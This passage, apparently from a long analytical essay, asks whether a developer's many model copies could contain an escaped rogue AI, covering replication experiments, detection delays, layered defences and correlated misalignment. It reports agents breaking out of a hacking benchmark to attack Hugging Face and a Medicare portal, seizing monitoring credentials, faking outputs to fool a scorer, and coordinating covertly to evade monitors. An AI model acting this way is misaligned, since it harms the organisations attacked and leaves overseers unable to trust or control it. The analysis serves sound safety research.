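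METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of rogue AIs, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. METR still gave lower priority to a special test threshold for rogue replication and concentrated on broader abilities, such as adapting and working autonomously. This makes sense given the costs above, because a model that can't run a business or a criminal operation unaided can't pay for many copies, even if it can hide them well.

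An escaped model could also steal hardware instead of paying for it, and there is now some experimental evidence on how well models do this.

### The Palisade experiment

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reported that models could break into other computers and copy themselves there. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, wrote that this was said to be the first known demonstration of its kind.

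The researchers put models in a controlled network and told them to find a weakness in another machine and use it to replicate. A model had to break into a web application, extract login credentials, copy over a set of weights and the harness, and start a working copy with the same instructions. The new copy could then attack the next machine. Each target machine had one of four kinds of flaw, including SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an ordinary input such as a search box.

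Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, succeeded in copying itself in 6 to 19% of attempts, depending on the flaw. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33%, and its copies needed only a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, but these two were copying Qwen's weights, not their own. The best success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

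The targets were easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved in the study, pointed out that the researchers had planted the flaws for the models to find. He compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the models to do much worse in a company with even moderate monitoring, Landymore reports in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. O'Reilly also thought that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would attract far too much attention.

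Size matters even more for a frontier model. At one gigabyte per second, 100 gigabytes takes less than two minutes to send, while 5 terabytes takes nearly an hour and a half. The receiving machine also needs terabytes of chip memory. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that a rogue AI would soon be able to copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. This is fairly easy to imagine for a model that fits on one chip, but almost no ordinary computer could run the strongest models at a useful speed.

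The experiment also covers only part of what an escaped model would have to do. *RepliBench*, an earlier set of 86 tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divided autonomous replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, copying them onto new hardware, and surviving there for a long time. The five frontier models they tested succeeded at many of the component tasks but did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. Palisade's results are good evidence that models have since improved at the copying stage. They don't show whether a model could get its own weights out of a well-guarded company, and they give little indication of how long the copies would last.

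A frontier model that escaped today would therefore probably start with a very small share of its developer's hardware. How much hardware it could add before anyone noticed is a separate question.

### What 10,000 copies are worth

The second premise, that strength grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies, is probably false for a lot of work. Suppose that useful work grows as the number of copies to the power 0.5, so that four times as many copies do only twice as much. Then:

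10,000^0.5 = 100

The developer's 10,000 to 1 lead in copies is worth 100 to 1 in work done. If the developer assigns 1% of its copies to defence, as in the earlier example, it has 100 defenders for each escaped copy, but they give it only a 10 to 1 lead in work done. That isn't enough if the attacker has a tenfold advantage of its own.

The power of 0.5 is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the true figure for such a contest. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* why there should be diminishing returns in research. Two teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one team would. Some steps also have to wait for others. Engineers cannot double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them join, because they have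 to find improvements, try them out, and then build on the results.

Large numbers of AIs doing research together also need to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other, and learn from each other's results. Trammell expects AIs to be better at this than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their notes. But copies also tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

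Trammell thinks a project can use only a limited number of researchers at any given time, which is in one respect worse for the developer than a power of 0.5. If the limit on some project were 1,000 copies, an escaped model with a full rack might be near it, and the developer's millions of copies beyond the limit would add nothing.

Much defensive work, however, is easier than research to divide among many copies. Defenders have to check millions of programs for flaws, read network logs, and warn thousands of companies, and copies can do most of these jobs at the same time. Ten times as many copies should get nearly ten times as much of this done. The developer's lead helps most with this sort of work, and least when progress depends on one difficult idea, such as a cure for a new disease or an explanation of why the model went wrong.

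### Could a cleverer model beat a larger number?

The comparison so far has been between sides with equally capable copies, but an escaped model might find a way to make itself more efficient or more intelligent.

Efficiency would have to improve enormously to close the gap by itself. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gain takes about three and a half years. Epoch AI earlier estimated that costs fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, so the same gain could take anywhere from about 16 months to just over four years. These figures probably overstate the gains from better algorithms, because cheaper chips have also lowered costs. An escaped model with one rack would need years' worth of progress that its developer didn't have, while one with 1% of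 the world's chips would need less than a year's worth.

Higher intelligence is harder to offset with numbers, because weaker workers can't do some tasks, however many of them there are. In its article on digital workers, Epoch AI notes that people can do many things that current AIs can't, no matter how much compute the AIs use. An escaped model that became much more capable than its former developer's copies might have a similar advantage over them.

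In one war game in Washington, an AI went conspicuously rogue and governments shut down AI systems around the world, but the lockdown took months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would outmanoeuvre everyone else, and one of them later described the result as a loss. This is weak evidence, since it rests on the players' opinions about a fictional superintelligence. They had also switched off every AI that might have competed with it, so the defenders had no copies left by the end.

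The usual reply is that the developer can search for the same improvements with far more compute. Suppose both sides are looking for the same breakthrough, it could turn up at any moment, and the developer does 100 times as much useful research. The escaped model then has about a 1 in 101 chance of finding it first. If it did, the developer would probably find the breakthrough later too, unless the first discovery had already decided the outcome.

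Good ideas also need testing, and tests use compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a formula from economics in which research labour and compute can only partly replace each other:

progress = (½ × compute^−0.2 + ½ × labour^−0.2)^−5

As research labour grows without limit, its term in the formula approaches zero. With compute fixed at 1, the rate of progress can never exceed (½)^−5, or 32, times its original level. Forethought rounds this limit to about 30, and it applies even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. If the formula is roughly right, a brilliant model with one rack would soon run short of hardware for its experiments.

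The reply seems strong as long as the developer keeps up its research and is willing to use what it finds. But a cautious developer may refuse to make its models more intelligent in ways it can't check, and the escaped model may be less careful.

### Two cases outside the argument

All these estimates assume that the escaped model has to find its own hardware, but a rogue model running on its developer's hardware doesn't need to. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 concluded that models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could already start small rogue deployments inside those companies. It also found that the models made too many obvious mistakes to keep such a deployment hidden from a serious investigation, as 80,000 Hours reports.

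The argument doesn't cover an escaped model with a government's protection either. A state could give it data centres, electricity and legal cover, and could refuse requests to shut it down. Elon Musk's company xAI had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at its two main data centres in Memphis at the end of 2025. If a government had given an escaped model that much hardware then, OpenAI's advantage in compute would have been only about 3 to 1. The developer would also be facing a state, and would need its own government's help.

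## Surprise and the delay before defenders respond

If a developer doesn't know that one of its models has escaped, it has no defenders, however many copies it runs. The copies keep answering customers, writing code and running experiments until somebody reassigns them. The assigned share, *a*, therefore starts at zero.

The number of the developer's copies working on defence rises only as people recognise the escape, decide what to do and reassign copies. The escaped model's ten copies can work on its plans from the first minute.

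### Three kinds of surprise

Defenders may not know that a model has escaped, or they may know it has escaped but not where it will attack. The model may also finish doing harm before anyone can respond. These problems need different remedies, and the developer's extra copies help with some more than others.

The outnumbered-rogue argument is weakest when the developer doesn't know its model has escaped, because it then won't use its copies against the rogue. Something close to this happened in July 2026. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems but did not know which model was responsible (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The model was OpenAI's own, yet OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

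If the defenders know about the escape but not the target, they have to spread out. Suppose the developer assigns 1,000 copies to protect 100 organisations, ten to each. If ten escaped copies all attack one organisation, they face only ten defenders there, despite the developer's 100 to 1 lead overall. The developer can move copies between jobs in minutes, so this initial concentration matters much less if the attack lasts for days. But the other 990 copies can help only if the victim notices the attack, asks for help and gives them access to its systems.

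An attacker can do some kinds of harm before defenders respond, such as publishing stolen secrets, wiping a company's records or releasing a pathogen. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents at Hugging Face went from running code on a single machine to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours while trying to get the answers to a test. An attacker trying to destroy those clusters could presumably have started then, and 100,000 defending copies arriving on Monday morning could only have helped repair the damage.

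### Growth during the delay

Delay also gives the escaped model time to multiply. If it starts with ten copies and doubles their number every week, then after *t* weeks it has:

10 × 2^t

The developer in this table keeps 100,000 copies throughout. The last column assumes that it assigns 1% of them to defence once it discovers the escape, and that all of these are loyal.

| Time before the developer responds | Escaped copies | *R* | Defenders per escaped copy |
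|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 9 days | 24 | 4,100 | 41 |
| 8 weeks | 2,560 | 39 | 0.4 |
| 12 weeks | 41,000 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| About 13 weeks | 100,000 | 1 | 0.01 |

A nine-day delay does little damage, but a twelve-week delay leaves the developer with a lead of only 2.4 to 1, even if it stops all other work and assigns every copy to defence.

The longest tolerable delay is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(R × a × f ÷ k), where *R* is the ratio on the day of the escape. With 1% assigned and one defender enough to offset one attacker, that is 6.6 weeks. If the attacker has a tenfold advantage (*k* = 10), it is 3.3 weeks. Because of the logarithm, having ten times as many copies adds only 3.3 weeks, which is less than the developer would gain by finding the escape a month sooner.

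Nobody has measured how fast an escaped model would multiply, so weekly doubling is an assumption. The escaped model would catch up in number in 13 days if its copies doubled daily, but it would need more than a year if they doubled monthly.

The need for hardware would probably slow a frontier model's growth long before it caught up with its developer. It would need roughly a GB200 rack to run at a useful speed. If it started with one rack and doubled weekly, it would have 4,096 racks after twelve weeks, equivalent to nearly 5% of the AI chips working worldwide at the end of 2025. At the prices worked out earlier, renting them would cost about $33 million a day. It is hard to see how anyone, let alone a model using false names, could rent that much hardware without attracting attention.

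A smaller model could spread through stolen machines instead, but it would run out of easy ones. If only 1,000 suitable machines had flaws it could exploit, it could never have more than 1,000, and their owners would repair some of them as it spread. Growth also leaves traces, such as unpaid bills, fraud complaints and break-ins, so an escaped model would have trouble growing quickly without being noticed.

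So 41,000 copies after twelve weeks is closer to a worst case than a forecast. That is less reassuring for harms that need only a few copies, because a model planning such a harm has no reason to replicate widely.

### How long the delays were in 2026

No AI model is known to have escaped, so detection delay has not been measured directly. The nearest evidence comes from agents that broke into other organisations' systems while their weights stayed with the developer.

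The dates for the Hugging Face attack come mostly from the two companies' own reports. In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent got into a government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The dates for that case come from OpenAI's account and the prime minister's, both summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The dates for Anthropic's cases come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google's case rests on a brief report by the Ukrainian news site BZH that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test.

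| Incident | Act | Detection | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI in mid-August | Government told on 10 September; public told later that month |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's test | May | By late September | By late September |

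The last two rows give only upper limits, because Anthropic and Google may have noticed well before the public heard. Axios reported that Meta had also admitted that its models hacked real systems during tests.

OpenAI was slower than the Hugging Face row suggests. The nine days run from the start of the break-in to the day OpenAI connected it with its own agents. But agents had first used a flaw in an internal software server to reach the internet on 26 May, eight weeks earlier, and OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the scanning to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

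A week later the agents' activity knocked out the server. OpenAI took it offline, found that agents had gained administrator access, rebuilt it, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

OpenAI therefore had enough alarms but too few people who understood what they meant. It isn't obvious that a hundred thousand more copies would have helped unless somebody had given them the authority to make decisions.

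Hugging Face had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Several of its security systems produced signals, but nobody connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing, and the company's investigators describe the successful route as hidden among thousands of failures, in passages reposted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The attack also happened on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

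Even so, Hugging Face cut the agents off about two and a half days after they first got in, a week before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Hugging Face is much smaller than OpenAI, but it found the attack first because its own machines were under attack and it had AI sorting through its security alerts.

Without some luck, OpenAI might have taken even longer to realise that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. It found out on 20 July, when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials they had found and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them after the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

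Attacks can also continue after defenders recognise them. The alert that finally led OpenAI to act came at 12:03 on 19 July, and its staff began shutting down the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and made themselves a new administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI deleted the account eight hours after the agents created it.

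### The Medicare case

The delays in the Medicare case were longer and happened one after another. OpenAI found the June activity only when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review old records, and it might not have looked otherwise. Government systems had not caught the activity, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

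OpenAI then waited nearly four weeks to tell the government. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Its email went to a public inbox that government staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, reported it to the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 96 days after the break-in. OpenAI had sent the email on day 84.

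For an escaped model, the roughly eight weeks until mid-August matter most, because the developer's own copies can start work as soon as the developer knows about the escape. In the growth table, a developer that took eight weeks to find out would be outnumbered if it assigned only 1% of its copies, but would still lead by 39 to 1 if it assigned them all.

### What these delays suggest about an escape

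None of these incidents shows weights leaving a developer's control, so the delay after an escape could be shorter or longer than in these cases. An escape might be easier to catch at the start because alarms and limits on outgoing data protect the weights.

The model would probably be harder to find once its weights are outside the developer's systems. OpenAI could reconstruct what its agents had done because they ran on its hardware and it had the records, including much of the models' written reasoning about their next steps. A developer has no such records of a model running on someone else's machines.

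The agents in these cases were also not trying very hard to hide from people. OpenAI found that some had tampered with their outputs to fool the software grading the test, but saw little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The agents did disguise their traffic, however. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face describing how it deciphered most of the agents' encrypted instructions. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the rest were unreadable without the key.

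Another set of OpenAI's agents gives a better idea of what hiding might look like. Fortune (2026), citing an independent group of researchers, reported that they used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits. Some of the messages were tips on avoiding human monitors, and when the wiki's moderators began deleting pages, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page. But about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. If an escaped model could last two months under the name "OpenAIResearcher", it would have little to fear from the people looking for it, and a more careful model might last much longer.

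Developers are improving their monitoring. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. This would greatly shorten the delay if it worked as planned. But OpenAI tested the system on an incident it already understood. The system can also read a model's reasoning only while the model runs on OpenAI's hardware, so it might catch a model preparing to leave but couldn't help find one that had already left.

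### How speed and layers affect the chance of a breach

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) gives a way to calculate how much slow detection hurts the defenders. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, imagines a target behind several layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions. Each layer only has to delay the attacker, which gives the defenders time to find it before it gets through the last one.

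Let *τ* be the average time an attacker needs to get past one layer, and *λ* the rate at which defenders find intruders. The product *λτ* measures the speed of detection relative to the speed of attack. If it is 1, defenders take about as long on average to find an intruder as the intruder takes to beat one layer. The chance that a single attack gets through *n* layers without the defenders finding it is:

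e^(−λτn)

With *N* independent attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N

Putting some numbers into the formula shows which quantities matter most:

| Detection speed relative to attack (*λτ*) | Layers | Attacks | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1,000 | 4% |

Doubling the number of attacks raises the risk of a breach from 4% to 9%. Halving the relative speed of detection makes a breach almost certain, and the defenders then need ten more layers to bring the risk back to its original level.

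At a relative speed of 1, only eight or nine extra layers would offset an increase from ten attacks to 41,000. But in this model, having more copies doesn't by itself protect the developer. Defending copies help only if they find intruders faster, add layers or make the existing layers harder to beat.

Lohn also considers attackers that learn. In this version, a layer that an attacker has beaten stays open to that attacker until the defenders discover it, at which point they repair everything. If each attempt has a probability *p* of beating a layer, the attacker fails an average of (1 − p)/p times before it succeeds. With a probability *u* of going unnoticed on each attempt, its chance of getting through all *n* layers unseen is roughly:

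u^(n(1−p)/p)

Suppose that there are 15 layers, each attempt has a 5% chance of beating a layer, and the defenders notice 5% of attempts. An attacker then needs about 285 failed attempts to get through, and the chance that the defenders notice none of them is less than one in two million. With 100,000 attackers, the chance that any of them succeeds is still under 5%. Doubling the number of layers reduces that chance to well below one in a million.

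These are encouraging results, and they depend on assumptions that the Hugging Face attack violated. Lohn assumes that attackers don't tell one another what they have learned, because defenders might be listening. OpenAI's agents, about 700 of which joined the attack by METR's count, posted credentials and techniques on a shared message board. If 100 agents pool their results, 285 attempts come to about three each. The defenders still have the same number of chances to notice something, but much less time to act on it. (OpenAI's staff did find an earlier version of the message board, on 27 June, which is the chance to listen in that Lohn had in mind. They let the test continue.)

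The formulas also assume that one failure doesn't open several layers at once. At Hugging Face, a misconfigured shared account meant that a single stolen credential gave administrator access to several clusters. A company that thinks it has 15 layers may have far fewer in practice. Lohn also assumes that defenders repair every layer as soon as they discover an attacker, but after OpenAI rebuilt its server in early July, agents got through it again within days.

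### Patrols and early hardening

The share of copies assigned to defence doesn't have to start at zero. A developer could keep some copies on defence all the time, as Boaz Barak's proposal for a fixed share of compute would allow. If 1% of 100,000 copies are always assigned to defence, 1,000 defenders are already working when ten copies escape. They can read network logs, follow up odd payments for computing power, or check who is moving large files without knowing about this particular escape.

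Lohn points out that AI could make such patrols much more sensitive. Security teams set their alarms to ignore a lot of suspicious activity because they don't have time to investigate every false alarm. If copies did the investigating, teams could lower the threshold for an alarm. Hugging Face's defence already worked partly like this, since AI sorting through its alerts first detected the attack. Copies also reconstructed the attack from the logs in hours, which Hugging Face thought would normally take days.

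Early hardening means repairing weaknesses before anyone attacks. Many copies can easily divide the work, and a repaired flaw stays repaired after the copy that found it moves on. Hardening also helps when nobody can predict the target of an attack, because defenders can strengthen most of the likely targets in advance. For harms that finish before anyone can respond, it is nearly the only useful defence. Since the attack, OpenAI has used its own models to look for vulnerabilities in its critical systems, and it plans to have them attack its research environment continually so that it can fix the weaknesses they find.

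Defenders can also slow attackers down deliberately, which increases *τ*. Lohn's examples are limiting how fast data can leave, locking accounts after failed attempts, and requiring a person to approve risky actions. A model that thinks 50 times as fast as a person still has to wait for that approval.

I think this is the best reply to the problem of surprise, but it changes the argument. In the revised version, the developer's many copies protect people through the work they do in the months before an escape. A developer that uses all its copies for customers and research gets almost none of this protection.

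A developer can harden its own systems, but it can't make a hospital install a software update and has no right to patrol a stranger's network, so the hospital needs its own defenders. Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test a model before an incident, and to make sure it is one they can run on their own machines. It found out in the middle of an incident that the commercial models wouldn't help.

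Patrols must also watch for the right things. OpenAI was monitoring its research systems in June, and the monitoring did raise an alert. Copies on patrol with the authority to stop a test might have acted sooner than the staff did. But they would also need broad access to the developer's systems, including those that guard its weights, and they would probably be copies of the same model they were meant to catch.

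## Whether copies of the same model share its misalignment

If a developer uses its own copies of an escaped model to stop it, those copies have the same weights as the model that misbehaved. The outnumbered-rogue argument holds only if the copies still help the developer stop it.

A reader of Barak's essay argued that AIs are far more alike than people are, so if people fail to align them, they will all end up misaligned for the same reason. *Correlated misalignment* means that copies of one model, or related models, have the same unwanted goals because they share weights or training. Barak's comparison with the police shows why this matters. A police force can tolerate a few corrupt officers because the rest don't become corrupt at the same time.

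### Four ways for copies to be alike

People worried about correlated misalignment often treat shared goals, shared behaviour, active coordination and shared blind spots as the same thing, though each affects a defence differently.

If copies have *shared goals*, each one pursues the same goals as the escaped model, whatever job it is doing. A copy assigned to search network logs would look for ways to let the escaped model go undetected, even if the escaped model had never contacted it.

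*Shared behaviour* doesn't require a lasting goal. Two copies in the same situation may do the same thing because the same weights are processing nearly the same text. A copy that would break out of a test it can't pass may still be good at searching logs, since that job never puts it in that situation. Copies in identical situations can still behave differently, because models usually choose their words partly at random. In Apollo Research's test, for instance, o1 tried to copy itself out in only 2% of cases.

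*Active coordination* means that copies exchange messages and divide up work. Copies with different goals can coordinate if each benefits, as people do. Coordination can also fail between copies with the same goals, because they can't reach each other or can't tell whether a message is genuine.

*Shared blind spots* are a problem even if every copy is loyal. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of missing a certain flaw. Three reviewers who make mistakes independently will all miss it only 0.1% of the time, but three copies that miss it for the same reason will all miss it 10% of the time. The escaped model probably has the same blind spot, so it may never find that flaw either. But it can keep testing disguises on its own copies until one fools them, and that disguise would probably fool the defenders too. The developer can also use the similarity, by putting its own copies in the escaped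 model's position and seeing what they do.

### Why the faithful share is not an average

In the inequality R × a × f > k, treating the faithful share, *f*, as an ordinary average can be badly wrong. A developer that sees a 10% risk of disloyalty might make this mistake by setting *f* at 0.9.

Suppose the developer assigns 1,000 copies to defence, and each has a 10% chance of being unfaithful, independently of the others. The number of faithful copies will almost always be between 870 and 930. Now suppose instead that all the copies have the same goals, and there is a 10% chance that those goals are bad. The average number of faithful copies is still 900, but there is a 90% chance that all 1,000 are faithful and a 10% chance that none are.

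Suppose the developer assigns 100 defenders to each escaped copy, and it takes ten to offset one attacker. If faults are independent across copies, about 90 of the 100 defenders are useful and the developer is safe. If the copies share the same goals, there is a one in ten chance that none of the defenders are useful and the developer loses. Assigning ten times as many copies doesn't reduce that chance, because the added copies would have the same goals.

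Real copies probably fall in between. If they share a tendency rather than a fixed goal, each copy has some probability of misbehaving in a given situation, and the fraction of 1,000 copies that misbehave will be close to that probability. But the developer doesn't know the probability in advance, and running more copies won't protect the developer if its estimate is wrong. The probability can also change for all the copies at once if their situation changes.

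### An escape as evidence

A developer might have good reasons to trust its model before a copy escapes. How much should the escape change the developer's trust in the copies still on its servers?

Consider two explanations. The model may be *generally misaligned*, with unwanted goals that influence it in most of its work. Or the escape may be a *context-specific failure*, in which a rare combination of circumstances led one copy to leave and the others would behave normally. The following figures are only illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Before the escape, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is generally misaligned. If it is, the chance of an escape is 20%. If it isn't, a context-specific failure leads to an escape with a probability of only 1%. After an escape, the chance that the model is generally misaligned is:

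(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.020 ÷ 0.029 ≈ 69%

If 1,000 developers were in this position, 100 would have a generally misaligned model, and 20 of those 100 would have an escape. Nine of the other 900 would also have an escape. So 20 of the 29 developers with an escape would have a generally misaligned model.

If general misalignment makes every defender unfaithful, the developer now has a 69% chance of having no faithful defenders. It would therefore lose about seven times in ten, even though an average of 31 of the 100 defenders assigned to each escaped copy would be faithful, well above the ten the developer needs.

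The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| General misalignment before the escape | Chance of escape if generally misaligned | Chance of escape if not | General misalignment after the escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1% | 69% |
| 1% | 20% | 1% | 17% |
| 30% | 20% | 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 2% | 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| 10% | 20% | 63% | 3% |

The chance that a generally misaligned model would escape might be much lower than 20%. If all its copies share its goals, it already has 100,000 allies on excellent hardware, and sending ten of them out could expose the rest. If that chance is 2%, an escape raises the probability of general misalignment only to 18%. But a model that expected its developer to retrain it or switch it off would have a strong reason to get some copies out first.

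The 63% in the last row comes from running the model on more tasks. The original 1% is the chance that any copy escapes through a context-specific failure, not the chance for each copy. If that is the risk over a million tasks, the risk over a hundred million is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. A developer that runs enough tasks should expect a freak failure sooner or later, and when one comes it shows little about the other copies. (This assumes that the 20% stays the same, which is reasonable if a generally misaligned model's copies would all make the same decision about leaving, and doubtful otherwise.)

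The player who described the Washington war game as a loss thinks such failures are nearly certain if nothing changes. The player expects somebody's copy to go rogue because a person tells it to, because it misreads a command, or because it "snaps". If the player is right, the probabilities towards the bottom of the table are more realistic. An escape on a person's orders is a different case, since it might show only that the model is obedient, and defending copies should be obedient too.

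If the developer has records of what the escaped copy was doing, it can also collect more evidence by putting other copies in the same situation and changing one detail at a time to see when they stop trying to escape. Nobody can do this with a human traitor. The results would be less useful if the model recognised that it was being tested.

### What the Hugging Face agents had in common

The attack on Hugging Face is the largest source of evidence on how many copies will join a rogue project, although none of the agents was defending anything. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, intending each to work alone. Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from their shared message board.

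About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, but the share that joined depends on which agents one counts:

| Group | Number of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Launched on the benchmark | Tens of thousands | Under 4% |
| Used the main message board by 13 July | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

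The 4% is not very reassuring, because most of the agents never used the board and nobody knows what they would have done if they had. The investigators saw transcripts only from agents that used it. The 58% is probably too low as a measure of willingness, because some of the 1,200 may have stopped running before the attack began. If an escaped model could get messages to the defenders, the 90% would be the most worrying precedent.

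Participation also rose suddenly. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them showed it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, more than 90% were taking part. Someone who had surveyed the agents the day before would have concluded that most could be left alone.

Of the four kinds of likeness, active coordination has the clearest evidence. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One agent approved such an experiment on condition that the volunteer accept "permadeath", and the volunteer went ahead. So self-interest might not stop the defenders from helping an escaped copy.

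The agents sometimes worked together poorly. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another impersonated a fellow agent by mistake. On the last day the investigators studied, at least 19 agents began using cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message.

Some agents also seem to have behaved alike without communicating. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that other agents had started a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes separately, also about five hours apart. Agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense on their own, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

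The case for shared goals is much weaker. The investigators had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, the software that would mark their work, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given one of these. One researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

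The copies seem to have responded in the same way to the same predicament, and communication made the behavior much worse. They do not seem to share a general wish to work against OpenAI. A copy given a job it can do might never behave this way.

But a copy that cares too much about its score could be a poor defender even if it had no sympathy for the escaped model, because it might fake its results. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had replaced the output of commands. All the cases the investigators found were small tests of the technique, meant to fool the scorer, but a defender could use the same technique to report a search it had never made.

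Very few agents objected to the attack. One described it as malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it would be social engineering (tricking people into helping), and the agent that proposed it complied. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but none did. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

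### A shared mistake, and an unreliable investigator

The agents also shared a false belief. To pass, each had to produce a secret piece of data called a flag, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. They concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would inspect their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

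Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. They had read the same paper and were reading each other's messages, so their identical weights may not have caused the mistake. The agents did correct some other mistakes. Several blamed a series of unexplained computer resets on memory shortages, but dropped the theory when others reported resets with plenty of memory free. A group of copies can catch its members' errors when contrary evidence keeps arriving. But to discover that the check didn't exist, an agent had to submit a flag and see what happened, and it stopped running once it had submitted.

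The investigation itself came close to testing the fourth premise. The three investigators had far too much text to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the attackers. This used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of the attackers had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying.

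Wijk and colleagues didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They also worried that reading about agents colluding might have made Sol more inclined to collude. Any defence would have this problem, because the defenders must read the messages, code and notes that an escaped model leaves behind. The example is only an anecdote, since nobody gave the same transcripts to an unrelated model to see whether it would judge them more harshly.

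### Experiments on protecting other models

The agents at Hugging Face were helping each other cheat. A defending copy would face a different choice, because its work could lead people to shut down another model.

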